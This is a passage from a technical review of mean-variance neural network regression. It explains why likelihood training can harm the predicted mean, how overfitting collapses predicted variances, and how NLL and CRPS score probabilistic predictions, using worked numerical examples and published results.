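Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, point out that two separate image networks may each have to learn the same basic features, such as edge detectors. Split training also works well only if the mean has nearly converged by the time of the switch, and the mean may become less accurate once the NLL starts updating it. Jordahn and colleagues add that the length of the initial phase needs tuning. In a simulation, Shukla and colleagues started the mean at its true value, the most favourable case, and found that likelihood training could still be unstable because individual residuals kept disturbing the covariance.

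Stirn and colleagues call a network faithful if adding a variance output doesn't make its mean less accurate. Their method guarantees this with two changes to NLL training. First, they multiply the mean's gradient by the predicted variance, which cancels the NLL's division by that variance and leaves μ − y. Second, they stop the variance head's gradient from changing the shared trunk. The trunk and the mean head then receive the same updates as in a network trained on squared error, while the variance head learns from the NLL. β-NLL with β = 1 makes only the first change, so the variance head's gradient still changes the trunk.

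They tested the methods on eleven public datasets, with all targets scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Four of the datasets show how much the results varied. The figures are root mean squared errors on held-out data:

| Dataset | Squared error and faithful | NLL | β-NLL, β = 0.5 | β-NLL, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval | 0.025 | 0.533 | 0.159 | 0.026 |
| Yacht | 0.023 | 0.657 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
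| Power plant | 0.220 | 0.227 | 0.224 | 0.223 |
| Red wine | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.767 |

The NLL made the error more than twenty times larger on the first two datasets and made little or no difference on the others.

However, a faithful network's mean can never be more accurate than the squared-error version's, as Stirn and colleagues acknowledge, and in a few of their experiments β-NLL did better. When some examples really are noisier than others, faithful training loses the benefit of giving them less weight, which reduced the error variance from 2.5 to 0.9 in the example of the clear and hazy images. The trunk may also discard information that the variance head needs, as in Jordahn and colleagues' example where the noise depends on an input that doesn't affect the mean. Shukla and colleagues object that the two heads are trained under conflicting assumptions, since the mean head is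 trained as if all noise had the same size and no correlations, while the covariance head is trained to estimate differences in size and correlations. On a sine wave whose noise grew with distance from zero, they found that faithful training overestimated the variance.

### Changing the outputs

In 2023 Immer and colleagues kept the NLL but changed the quantities that the network outputs. A Gaussian can be described by its mean and variance or by two other numbers, called its natural parameters:

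η₁ = μ / v and η₂ = −1 / 2v

A mean of 310 and a variance of 4 become η₁ = 77.5 and η₂ = −0.125. *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022) describes a simple way to produce η₁ and η₂ from two outputs. The first output is η₁, and η₂ is −½ times the exponential of the second, so it is always negative.

The gradient of the NLL with respect to η₁ is μ − y, which is not divided by the variance. Because μ = vη₁, the same step in η₁ also moves the mean further when the variance is larger. The gradient with respect to η₂ is μ² + v − y², the difference between the predicted average of y² and its observed value.

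The evidence for this method is mixed. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) reports that training took more steps but was much more stable. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle-physics study, the natural parameters gave the least accurate means of the three methods tested on noise-free data. The ordinary NLL gave the most accurate means, ahead even of squared error. Shukla and colleagues object that the method assumes a single output. It is still a standard point of comparison, along with β-NLL and faithful training. The experiments on atmospheric data in *CAAL* (2026) include all three.

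### Several outputs

With several outputs, the predicted covariance can slow the mean in one direction more than in others. For a residual vector r, the gradient of the NLL with respect to the covariance matrix is

½ Σ⁻¹ (Σ − r rᵀ) Σ⁻¹

which would be zero at Σ = r rᵀ, the residual times its transpose. For the residual (2, 1), this matrix has variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 2. Its rows, (4, 2) and (2, 1), are multiples of each other, so it has rank one, and its ellipse is a line segment pointing from the predicted mean towards the target. It isn't a valid covariance, because it has no width in the other direction. Training on this one example would push Σ ever closer to it without reaching it.

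Over many similar images, the best covariance is the average of r rᵀ, where r is the residual. This average equals the noise covariance plus b bᵀ, where b is the error of the predicted mean. Suppose that early in training the predicted corner is off by (20, 10) pixels for a certain kind of image, and that the noise is uncorrelated with a variance of 1 in each coordinate. The error is √500 ≈ 22.4 pixels long, so the best covariance has a variance of 500 + 1 = 501 along the line from the predicted corner to the true one and 1 across it.

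The gradient with respect to the mean is now Σ⁻¹(μ − y), which divides the error's component along the line by 501 and leaves the component across it unchanged. The 22.4-pixel error therefore contributes an average gradient of only 22.4 / 501 = 0.045 along the line, while random noise across the line, which requires no correction, contributes gradients with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the example's loss by a single number can't correct this imbalance, because it scales both directions equally.

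Shukla and colleagues observed this alignment in a simulation with two outputs. They started the predicted distribution away from the true one, with equal variances and no correlation, and within a few iterations its ellipse was aligned with the line between the two means. Faithful training removes the effect on the mean because it multiplies the gradient by the whole covariance matrix. But it still fits the covariance to the residuals, and in their simulation the convergence of the covariance was also unstable. This was partly why they trained with the Wasserstein distance instead.

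### Is the optimisation really to blame?

Jordahn and colleagues disagree with much of this account. In 2026 they compared training on squared error, the NLL, β-NLL, natural parameters and the faithful method, using molecules, photographs of faces and tabular data. They used the error of the predicted mean on held-out data to decide when to stop each run, and rescaled the variances afterwards. To their surprise, all the methods predicted the mean with similar accuracy. In estimating age from photographs, for instance, the average error was 4.86 years with the NLL and 4.88 with squared error.

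Some researchers suspect that their predecessors stopped training too soon because they monitored the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on validation data, the held-out examples used to decide when to stop. A network's predicted variances can become too small for new data while its predicted mean is still improving. The validation NLL then rises, and anyone who stops at its lowest point keeps a mean that is not fully trained.

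This explanation fits much of the evidence from Seitzer and colleagues. They chose their sliding and robot-arm models by validation likelihood, and training with the NLL gave 2.8 and 1.6 times the error of training with squared error. They chose their models for estimating depth from photographs by the accuracy of the mean, and there the NLL gave an error only 2% higher.

Early stopping can't explain the poor fit to the sine wave, because that network trained for 100 times as many updates as it needed with squared error and still fitted its training data badly. Stirn and colleagues stopped training according to the validation error of the mean, and the NLL still did badly on several datasets. Their results are not decisive, because they stopped a run after 100 updates without improvement, and a mean that was learning slowly could have met that criterion and still caught up later. *GT-PSSM*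 (2026), a method for detecting anomalies in time series, adopted β-NLL because likelihood training often failed to fit the mean.

Network size probably explains part of the disagreement. Jordahn and colleagues used large modern networks that could fit every training example, and Seitzer and colleagues had already found that larger networks tended to do better under the NLL. The noise level probably matters too. The NLL did the most damage on three of Stirn and colleagues' eleven datasets, the three that squared error fitted most closely. A close fit allows tiny variances, which give the well-fitted examples enormous weight. On noisy data such as the wine ratings, the variances can't justifiably fall so low. But low noise doesn't always cause trouble, since the NLL beat squared error on the noise-free physics data.

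Both sides accept the division by the variance as a mathematical fact, but they disagree about how often it does lasting harm. The 2026 results suggest that the plain NLL is usually adequate for a large network trained on moderately noisy data until the mean stops improving on held-out examples. The risk is greater for a small network or for data with very little noise. In either case, training the same network once on squared error will show whether the NLL has made the mean worse.

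## How overfitting shrinks the predicted variance

A network with enough adjustable weights can overfit until its predicted mean equals every training target, noise included. The training residuals are then all zero, and the NLL keeps falling as the predicted variances shrink toward zero. The network still makes errors on new images, so the variances it predicts for them are far too small.

### From zero residuals to zero variance

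For a residual r, the gradient of the NLL with respect to the predicted variance v is (v − r²) / 2v², so training normally moves v towards r². If the residual is zero, the gradient is 1 / 2v, which is always positive, so each training step lowers v. The gradient also grows as the variance shrinks, from 0.125 at a variance of 4 to 2 at 0.25 and 50 at 0.01. A network that outputs the logarithm of the variance has a constant gradient of 0.5 instead, but its variance still shrinks towards zero. The NLL has no minimum in this case, because its ½ ln v term falls without limit as v approaches zero.

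Fitting a single example exactly is enough to shrink the predicted variance, as Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*. The network only has to be flexible enough to lower the variance at that input without changing it much at neighbouring ones.

The collapse comes from having a single target per input. If each input had many different targets, no predicted mean could fit them all. The average NLL would then be lowest when the predicted variance equaled the expected squared error, which is never below the noise variance. Wong-Toi and colleagues make this point in their 2025 paper and limit their claims about collapse to finite training sets.

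### A linear example

In linear regression, exact formulas give the size of the effect. Suppose each of 100 training targets is a weighted sum of 50 inputs plus noise with variance 4. The inputs are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and least squares estimates the 50 weights.

The 100 noise values form a vector in a 100-dimensional space. Least squares adjusts 50 weights, which cancels the part of this vector that lies in a 50-dimensional subspace. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so on average half of its squared length remains. The average squared training residual is therefore 4 × 50/100 = 2. A single variance fitted to these residuals by maximum likelihood would also be 2, half the noise variance of 4.

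Fitting the noise in the training targets shrinks the residuals but adds error to the weights. Averaged over possible training sets, the error of each weight has a variance of 4 / (100 − 50 − 1) = 0.082. For a new example, the 50 weight errors add 50 × 0.082 = 4.08 to the expected squared error, and the noise in the new target adds another 4. The total is 8.08, about four times the stated variance of 2. A 95% interval based on the stated variance would contain only about two thirds of new targets.

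With p weights, n training points and a noise variance of s², the expected squared residual is s²(1 − p/n) on the training data and s²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) on new data. These formulas hold as long as p is less than n − 1. With more weights than points, many sets of weights fit the training targets exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. The table covers both situations for 100 points and a noise variance of 4. For simplicity, the true weights are all zero, so the targets are pure noise:

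| Fitted weights | Average squared training residual | Expected squared test error | Test error / training residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.45 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 8.08 | 4.0 |
| 90 | 0.4 | 44.0 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 4.44 | Infinite |

The model with 1,000 weights fits every training target exactly, yet it predicts new targets as well as the model with 10. It fits the noise with only a tiny change in each weight, and these changes mostly cancel out on a new example. This is called benign overfitting, and it explains how a network's mean can stay accurate on test data while its predicted variance collapses. Real targets also contain a signal. If the signal were spread evenly over all 1,000 inputs, the model would miss about nine tenths of it, so good accuracy also depends on the signal lying in relatively few strong features.

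The standard statistical correction for fitted parameters is to divide the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n. With 50 weights, this raises the estimate from 2 to 4, which is the correct noise variance but still leaves out the error in the fitted weights. Neural networks also have no equally simple count of the parameters used to fit noise.

With several outputs, overfitting in linear regression shrinks every entry of the predicted covariance matrix by the same factor. Suppose the noise has the covariance matrix from the runway example, with variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1.2. With 50 weights per output, the training residuals would have variances of 2 and 0.5 and a covariance of 0.6, and the test residuals would have variances of 8.08 and 2.02 and a covariance of 2.42. The correlation is 0.6 in all three cases, so the predicted ellipse would have the right shape and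 tilt, but its axes would be about half as long as they should be. A neural network can fit some outputs more closely than others, so it may also distort the shape.

### The collapse in trained networks

Jordahn and colleagues measured the collapse on real data. In one task, they trained networks on 110,000 small molecules to predict the energy of a particular electron orbital. On new molecules, a network trained on the NLL predicted the mean as accurately as one trained on squared error, but its average NLL was 212. This implies that the squared residual was on average more than 400 times the predicted variance. Multiplying every variance by one constant, chosen on held-out data, lowered the NLL to −2.28.

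Methods that keep the variance from harming the fit of the mean did not stop the predicted variance from collapsing. On the same task, the NLL before rescaling was 81 with β-NLL, 346 with natural parameters and 417 with faithful training. In many cases, though, molecules with larger predicted variances still tended to have larger errors.

The collapse did not occur in every case. Rescaling made little difference for one of the ten molecular properties (the energy of a molecule's vibrations at absolute zero) and for two tabular datasets. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that training stopped before the tabular networks could fit every target, but did not test this.

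### Penalising complexity in both outputs

Regularisation is a general remedy for overfitting. It adds a penalty for complexity to the loss, usually a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. Wong-Toi and colleagues used one network for the mean and another for the precision, which is one divided by the variance, and gave each its own penalty. They wrote the loss with two settings, ρ and γ, both between 0 and 1:

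ρ × NLL + (1 − ρ) × [γ × (squared weights for the mean) + (1 − γ) × (squared weights for the precision)]

The setting ρ determines how much the data count relative to the penalties. At ρ = 1 there is no regularisation, and near 0 the data have almost no effect on the networks. The setting γ divides the regularisation between the two networks, and at γ = 1 all of it applies to the mean network.

They trained networks at 22 values of each setting, with six random starting points per combination, and found five kinds of result:

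| Regularisation | Predicted mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong on both | Flat | Constant |
| Strong on the mean, weaker on the precision | Flat | Large enough to cover the signal as well as the noise |
| Weak on the mean | Passes through the training targets | Close to zero |
| Enough on the mean to prevent overfitting, very little on the precision | Leaves large residuals | Matches each squared training residual |
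| A narrow region in between | Follows the signal | Follows the noise |

Wong-Toi and colleagues measured the average squared slope of the predicted mean as they varied the settings, and found that it jumped abruptly between a flat mean and one that fits all the noise. The test error of the mean changed more gradually, which allows for the narrow region where both outputs work. In their 2025 paper, they also report that near some boundaries, networks with identical settings overfitted or underfitted depending on their random starting point.

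A simplified calculation shows how such a jump can happen. Suppose the predicted mean is always a fraction c of the target, and the variance always equals the average squared residual. Apart from a constant, the average NLL is then ln(1 − c). Add a penalty of k × c² and start training at c = 0:

| Penalty strength k | Fraction of each target that the mean reproduces |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 3 | 21% |
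| 2 | 50% |
| Anything below 2 | 100% |

When k is below 2, training never settles at a partial fit. As the mean improves, the residuals and the predicted variance shrink, and the smaller variance strengthens the pull on the mean faster than the penalty can offset it.

### A theory borrowed from physics

Wong-Toi and colleagues explain their results with a field theory, a tool from physics for finding the function that minimises a total energy. They replace the two networks with arbitrary smooth functions of the input, and they replace the penalties on squared weights with penalties on the functions' average squared slopes. The theory therefore doesn't depend on a particular network design.

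Without regularisation, the theory has no solution. For the mean to be optimal, the residual must be zero at every input, and the optimal variance equals the squared residual. The variance would then have to be zero, but a Gaussian density requires a positive variance.

The 2025 paper also concludes that the problem has a proper solution only if both the mean and precision functions have a penalty, but the argument for this is weaker. Wong-Toi and colleagues set the mean equal to every target and the precision equal to a constant. A constant has no slope, so it has no penalty, and raising it lowers the loss without limit. They apply this argument to the cases where one penalty is missing, but it also works when both are present, because the penalty on the mean then adds only a fixed amount to the loss. Their proof that a solution exists with both penalties assumes an upper limit on the precision,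 which would stop the loss from falling forever even without penalties.

The networks are trained with a penalty on their squared weights, and a higher precision requires larger weights. If the penalty covers all of the precision network's weights, it eventually outgrows the logarithm of the precision and stops the predicted variance from collapsing. A penalty on the mean still helps keep the mean from memorising noise.

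The evidence for the boundaries is numerical. Wong-Toi and colleagues solved the theory's equations on a grid of 4,096 points for simulated curves with one input, and the solutions had the same general pattern as the networks, with somewhat softer boundaries. The theory does not prove where the boundaries lie or that they must be sharp.

### Searching along a line

Trying 22 values each of ρ and γ requires 484 combinations. Wong-Toi and colleagues propose searching only the line ρ = 1 − γ, which would require 22. When ρ is near 0, regularisation is strong and falls almost entirely on the mean. As ρ increases, both penalties weaken, and the penalty on the mean weakens faster. At ρ = 0.9, for example, the penalties relative to the NLL are 0.011 for the mean and 0.1 for the precision. In all of their real datasets, the line crossed a region where both outputs did well on test data, but this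 is not guaranteed for other datasets.

They tested the search on simulated curves with 64 training points, on four public datasets with between 204 and 6,379 training examples, and on about 10 million examples from a climate simulation, where the task was to predict the sunlight reaching the ground. The table compares the mean squared error of the predicted mean with that of β-NLL. The targets have a standard deviation of about 1, so predicting the average every time would give an error of about 1. Where a cell has two values, tables within the same paper disagree:

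| Dataset | Line search | β-NLL, 2023 paper | β-NLL, 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave | 0.80 | 4.41 | 0.69 or 4.41 |
| Concrete | 0.11 | 14.99 | 0.55 |
| Housing | 1.22 | 852 | 0.32 |
| Power plant | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 or 0.10 |
| Yacht | 0.01 | 34 or 340 | 0.01 |
| Sunlight | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

The line search results are the same in both papers, but most of the β-NLL results changed, some enormously. The search seems to prevent very poor results on three datasets in the 2023 paper, but its advantage is modest in the 2025 paper, where it does worse than predicting the average on the housing data.

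Wong-Toi and colleagues also report the mean squared difference between the predicted standard deviation and the absolute residual. If the errors are Gaussian and the standard deviations are correct, this should be about 40% of the mean squared error. It was 41% on the sunlight data, which is consistent with good calibration. If the predicted standard deviation is zero, the mean squared difference equals the mean squared error. Both were 0.7968 on the sine wave, which suggests that the predicted variance had collapsed to zero. The ratio was 98% on the power plant data and 99% on the yacht data, so the predicted standard deviations there were probably much too small for the largest errors.

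The method for choosing the settings may explain this. It took the midpoint between the point on the line with the lowest error of the mean and the point with the lowest error of the standard deviation. But both errors were measured on the training data, where a network that has memorised every target and predicts no variance gets a perfect score. It would be safer to measure them on held-out data. Average calibration would be a poor criterion, because the networks on the line with the best calibration scores were often severely underfitted.

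Even searching along a single line takes a lot of computation. Wong-Toi and colleagues tried about 100 points on the line and trained the networks on three of the small datasets for 500,000 passes through the data. The experiments in the 2023 paper took about 400 hours on graphics processors in total. The researchers had hoped to calculate good settings directly from the field theory, but their numerical solutions were not accurate enough.

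Jordahn and colleagues object that such tuning is often infeasible for large models. They also doubt that regularising the mean is the right remedy, because a very large network's predictions can keep improving after it has fitted every training target. They prefer to fit the variance on held-out data, where the residuals are not zero.

### Features that leave out the noise

Fitting the variance separately has its own risk. The usual method is to train the network to predict the mean, freeze it, and attach a variance head to its last hidden layer. The head's only inputs are then the features that the network computes to predict the mean, and these may not contain the information that the variance depends on.

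In the example from Jordahn and colleagues, y = a·x₁ + b·x₂²·ε, so x₂ affects only the noise, and training on squared error does not encourage the network to keep it. If the last layer depends only on x₁, the inputs (3, 1) and (3, 2) produce identical features. Any variance head on that layer must then give them the same variance, although their true variances differ by a factor of 16. More data or a more flexible head would not help. In the runway example, x₂ could be haze, which doesn't move the corner but makes it harder to locate. Training both outputs together can avoid the problem because the variance head's gradient encourages the network to keep x₂, but faithful training blocks that gradient.

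The features can also contain x₂ in a form that the variance head can't use. For example, one feature might be x₂ itself. With b = 1, the true variance is 16 at x₂ = −2, zero at x₂ = 0 and 16 at x₂ = 2. A linear head multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a function that keeps the variance positive. Its output can only rise or only fall as x₂ increases, so it can't be large at both ends and small in the middle. A head with a hidden layer of its own could fit this shape.

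Jordahn and colleagues argue that classifiers are less vulnerable to lost features than regression networks. A classifier's confidence comes from the same score as its decision, so if that score changes smoothly, confidence must be low near the boundary between two classes. For example, if the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the predicted class's probability can't exceed 73% half a unit from the boundary. A regression network outputs its variance separately from its mean, so a smooth mean doesn't limit its confidence in this way.

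The example proves that features learned for the mean can make the variance unlearnable. Jordahn and colleagues hypothesized that this also happens in real networks. They tested the hypothesis on 13 prediction tasks by attaching variance heads to different layers of networks trained only for the mean. A linear head on the last layer always did worse than a linear head on the best earlier layer. Giving the last layer a more flexible head closed the gap completely on ten tasks and partly on another, so in most cases the last layer still contained the information about the variance, but in a form that a linear head could not use.

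The flexible head didn't close the gap on the other two tasks, which were estimating age from photographs and predicting one of the molecular properties. This is consistent with a real loss of information but doesn't prove it, because a different head might have succeeded. The flexible heads were also very sensitive to how strongly Jordahn and colleagues regularised them, and some failed badly.

The problem also seems to depend on the network's design. Jordahn and colleagues examined two large models that predict the energies of molecules, each trained on at least 100 million examples. In one of them, UMA, earlier layers gave better variances than later ones. In the other, AllScAIP, which uses the transformer architecture common in language models, all layers gave about equally good variances.

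## Scoring predictions by likelihood

The NLL used to train a mean-variance network can also score it, provided the score is computed on held-out data, because the model's parameters have adapted to the noise in the training data. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, shows this effect in a simulation by fitting a Gaussian model with an input-dependent variance to 20 points. On those points, the fitted model's average NLL was 1.39, which is lower, and so better, than the 1.42 of the distribution that generated them. On 2,000 new points, spread over a wider range of inputs, the fitted model scored 1.67 and the true distribution 1.46.

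### Entropy plus divergence

Suppose the targets at some input have the true density g, and the model predicts the density f. Over many targets, the average NLL approaches −∫ g(y) ln f(y) dy. Adding and subtracting ln g(y) splits this into two parts:

expected NLL = −∫ g(y) ln g(y) dy + ∫ g(y) ln [g(y) / f(y)] dy

The first part is the entropy of the true distribution. It measures how spread out the targets are and doesn't depend on the model. The second part is the KL divergence, the extra NLL from predicting f when the true distribution is g. It can't be negative, because −ln x is at least 1 − x for any positive x. Setting x = f/g and averaging over g shows that the KL divergence is at least ∫ g − ∫ f = 1 − 1 = 0. It equals zero only if the two distributions are the same.

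The true distribution is therefore the only prediction that minimizes the expected NLL. A score with this property is a strictly proper scoring rule. *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2007) gives the general theory. A score is proper, but not strictly, if the true distribution achieves the best expected value but other distributions can tie with it. Squared error is an example, because every distribution with the right mean gets the same score. Valdenegro-Toro lists squared error as improper, but only because his definition doesn't allow ties.

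Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. One early proposal added the predicted variance to the squared residual. If the noise variance is 4 and the predicted mean is correct, a network that predicts the correct variance scores 4 + 4 = 8 on average, while a network that predicts zero variance scores 4, which is better. Averaging the density without the logarithm also favours predictions that are too narrow, as Gneiting and Raftery show.

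The NLL also distinguishes between calibrated networks that differ in sharpness. The three networks that located the runway corner with calibrated variances of 2,504, 912 and 4 have expected NLLs of 5.33, 4.83 and 2.11.

### The cost of a wrong variance

If both distributions are Gaussian, the KL divergence has a simple formula. Let the true mean and variance be m and s², and the predicted ones μ and v. The expected squared residual is s² + (μ − m)², so the expected NLL is [s² + (μ − m)²] / 2v + ½ ln v + ½ ln 2π. The entropy is ½ ln s² + ½ ln 2π + ½. Subtracting it leaves

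KL = ½ [(s² + (μ − m)²) / v − 1 + ln(v / s²)]

When the mean is right, only the ratio r = v / s² of the predicted to the true variance matters:

excess NLL = ½ (1/r − 1 + ln r)

| Predicted variance / true variance | Excess NLL |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.20 |
| 0.1 | 3.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 1.81 |

Small errors in the predicted variance barely affect the average loss. A variance that is 10% too large or too small adds less than 0.003. For large errors, overconfidence raises the loss much more than underconfidence. If the predicted variance is 100 times too small, every squared residual counts 100 times as much as it should, and the logarithm offsets only a small part of the increase. If the variance is 100 times too large, the error term shrinks towards zero and the logarithm raises the loss modestly. Likewise, in the example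 of the aircraft's sensor, a variance 16 times too small did far more harm than one 16 times too large.

The direction of this asymmetry depends on the distribution. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that the NLL penalises too small a scale more heavily than too large a scale for several families, including the Gaussian, but penalises too large a scale more heavily for the inverse gamma family.

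With d outputs, a true covariance S, a predicted covariance Σ and an error b in the mean, the formula becomes

KL = ½ [tr(Σ⁻¹S) + bᵀ Σ⁻¹ b − d + ln(|Σ| / |S|)]

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the runway corner, with variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1.2, setting the covariance to zero leaves the trace at 2. The determinant rises from 2.56 to 4, and the excess is ½ ln(4 / 2.56) = 0.22, the same loss as before.

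### Two faults with the same score

The formula for one output combines the error of the mean and the error of the variance in a single number, so different models can score the same. For example, if the noise variance is 1, a model with a perfect mean and a predicted variance of 0.25 gets almost the same expected score as a model whose mean is off by 2 and whose predicted variance is 5.

| | Right mean, variance 0.25 | Mean off by 2, variance 5 |
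|---|---|---|
| Excess NLL | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Root mean squared error | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| Expected squared error / predicted variance | 4 | 1 |
| Targets inside the 95% interval | 67% | 99% |

Multiplying the first model's variance by 4 would remove that model's entire excess score. The second model's variance already equals its expected squared error, so only a more accurate mean, not a rescaled variance, would lower its score.

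Writing b for the error of the mean and q for the predicted variance divided by the expected squared error, s² + b², separates the two faults:

KL = ½ ln(1 + b²/s²) + ½ (1/q − 1 + ln q)

The first model's excess comes entirely from the second term, and the second model's comes entirely from the first. On real data, the mean squared test residual estimates s² + b², so the second term is easy to calculate for a model with a constant variance. Calculating the first term requires the noise variance, which is usually unknown.

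This ambiguity affects published comparisons. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, discuss a well-known paper on Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network. The method's likelihoods were as good as or better than those of two rival methods on all ten benchmark datasets. But its root mean squared error was also lower on nine of them, so the better likelihoods may have come from more accurate predicted means. A model with a better held-out likelihood can also have a larger root mean squared error, as Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) show with examples in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*.

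### Outliers and the wrong shape

Under a Gaussian prediction, the NLL grows with the square of the residual, so a few large misses can dominate the average. Suppose a network predicts a variance of 4 on 1,000 runway images. This variance is correct for 999 of them, but on the last image the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway and misses the corner by 100 pixels. That image has an NLL of 100² / 8 + 1.61 = 1,252, which raises the average from 2.11 to 3.36. A network that made no such mistake but predicted a quarter of the correct variance on every image would have a better average NLL of 2.92.

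Whether one confident error should dominate the average score depends on the application. A landing system should perhaps score very badly if it makes one such error in a thousand images. But the average depends more on that image than on the other 999, and a second test set without such an image would give a very different result.

The score can be hard to estimate for Bayesian models because their predicted density is an average over many random draws of the parameters, and at an outlier only a few draws may contribute noticeably to it. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, found that the standard estimate of the score can then be extremely variable and severely biased. A single mean-variance network avoids this problem because its density is calculated directly from a formula.

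The predicted distribution can also have the wrong shape. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, a Gaussian with exactly the right mean and variance still has an excess NLL of 0.07. Adjusting the mean or variance can't remove this excess, which is as large as the excess from predicting a variance 80% too large when the errors are Gaussian.

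Predicting a Gaussian worsens the NLL more when the targets have two peaks. In *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024) generated targets equally likely to lie on either of two curves. A group of networks that together predicted one Gaussian had an NLL of 0.81, and a network that could predict any shape had −0.65. The lowest expected NLL for any Gaussian on this problem is about 0.78, so nearly all of the gap between the two models came from the Gaussian's shape rather than its variance.

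The expected NLL of a Gaussian prediction depends only on the mean and variance of the true distribution, so it is the same for two-peaked targets as for bell-shaped ones with the same mean and variance. Comparing Gaussian models by NLL therefore cannot show that the Gaussian shape is wrong. Detecting this requires fitting a more flexible model or examining the residuals.

### Units, constants and sample size

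A probability density is a probability per unit of the target, so its value depends on the unit. If the runway coordinates are in tenths of a pixel instead of pixels, every density is ten times smaller and every NLL rises by ln 10 = 2.30 per output. Dividing all coordinates by an image width of 1,000 pixels lowers the NLL by 6.91, which takes the ideal network from 2.11 to −4.80. The network's predictions are equally good in all three cases. *Evaluation of Predictive Uncertainty*, from the documentation of the Lightning UQ Box software library, wrongly puts densities between 0 and 1, which would rule out a negative NLL.

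Many researchers rescale targets to a standard deviation of 1 for training. In the benchmark that Sluijterman and colleagues describe, the usual procedure is to undo this rescaling before calculating the likelihood, and skipping that step changes the score reported for the same model. The score also depends on the formula used. Valdenegro-Toro leaves out the factor of ½ and the constant ½ ln 2π, which would change the ideal network's score from 2.11 to 2.39.

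Even with the same units and formula, the best achievable NLL differs between datasets because it depends on the entropy of the data. In experiments by Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues, the true distribution scored −0.90 on one artificial dataset and −0.15 on another. NLL can rank models on the same test data, but the entropy is usually unknown, so NLL can't show how close the best model is to the true distribution.

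The ranking also has sampling error. Deshpande and colleagues put an interval of two standard errors around each model's average score and prefer one model only if the intervals don't overlap. Lindgren recommends taking the difference between the two models' scores on each example and computing the standard error of the average difference. This method is much more sensitive because both models are scored against the same noise. Suppose one network predicts the correct variance and another predicts a variance 25% too large, which worsens its average score by only 0.012. Separating their intervals would take about 48,000 test images, but the average difference would exceed two standard errors with about 600.

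### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is another strictly proper score, and it is less sensitive to extreme misses. Let F(z) be the predicted probability that the target is at most z. The ideal forecast would put this at 0 for every z below the observed target y and at 1 from y upwards. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between the two curves:

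CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

where 1{z ≥ y} is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation σ, and with z now standing for the standardised residual (y − μ) / σ, Gneiting and Raftery give a formula that needs no integration. With the sign chosen so that lower is better, it is

CRPS = σ [z (2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

Here φ is the density of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from it is at most z. Lightning UQ Box's documentation has an extra minus sign in front of the formula, so better predictions score higher. The CRPS has the same unit as the target. It approaches the absolute error as the predicted variance goes to zero, so it can be used to compare a network that predicts a distribution with one that predicts only a number.

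Suppose a network misses the runway corner by 10 pixels:

| Predicted variance | NLL | CRPS (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.25 | 200.2 | 9.7 |
| Approaching 0 | Grows without limit | Approaches 10 |

Reducing the variance from 4 to 0.25 makes the NLL 14 times larger but raises the CRPS by less than a tenth. The 100-pixel miss on one image raises the average NLL of 1,000 images by 1.25 but raises their average CRPS only from 1.13 to 1.23 pixels. *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025), a study of economic forecasts, uses the CRPS partly for this reason.

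This robustness comes with a weaker penalty for overconfidence. For a noise variance of 1 and a correct mean, predicting a variance of 0.25 raises the expected CRPS by 0.046, while predicting 4 raises it by 0.092. The NLL penalises the narrower forecast more. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the CRPS always favours the narrower of two such forecasts, whatever the shape of the distribution. They also used both scores to rank teams that forecast Covid-19 deaths. The same forecast came first under both, but one team moved from sixth under the NLL to second under the CRPS, and another fell from fourth to eighth. Both scores are strictly proper, but this guarantees only that they agree that a perfect forecast is best.

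The CRPS also gives more weight to noisy examples. Halving the correct standard deviation raises the expected CRPS by 0.046 pixels on a clear image with a noise variance of 1 and by 0.137 pixels on a hazy one with a variance of 9, whereas it raises the expected NLL by 0.81 on both. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) covers a scaled version of the CRPS, due to Bolin and Wallin, that depends less on the noise level, and describes it as more suitable for comparing distributions of different widths. For several outputs, the energy score generalises the CRPS.

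### What to report beside the NLL

The root mean squared error belongs next to every NLL, since it shows whether a difference could come from the means. Ethier (2025), in *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty*, adds two more figures, the share of targets inside the 95% intervals and the average width of those intervals. The task was to predict how much a radio signal weakens between transmitter and receiver, measured in decibels:

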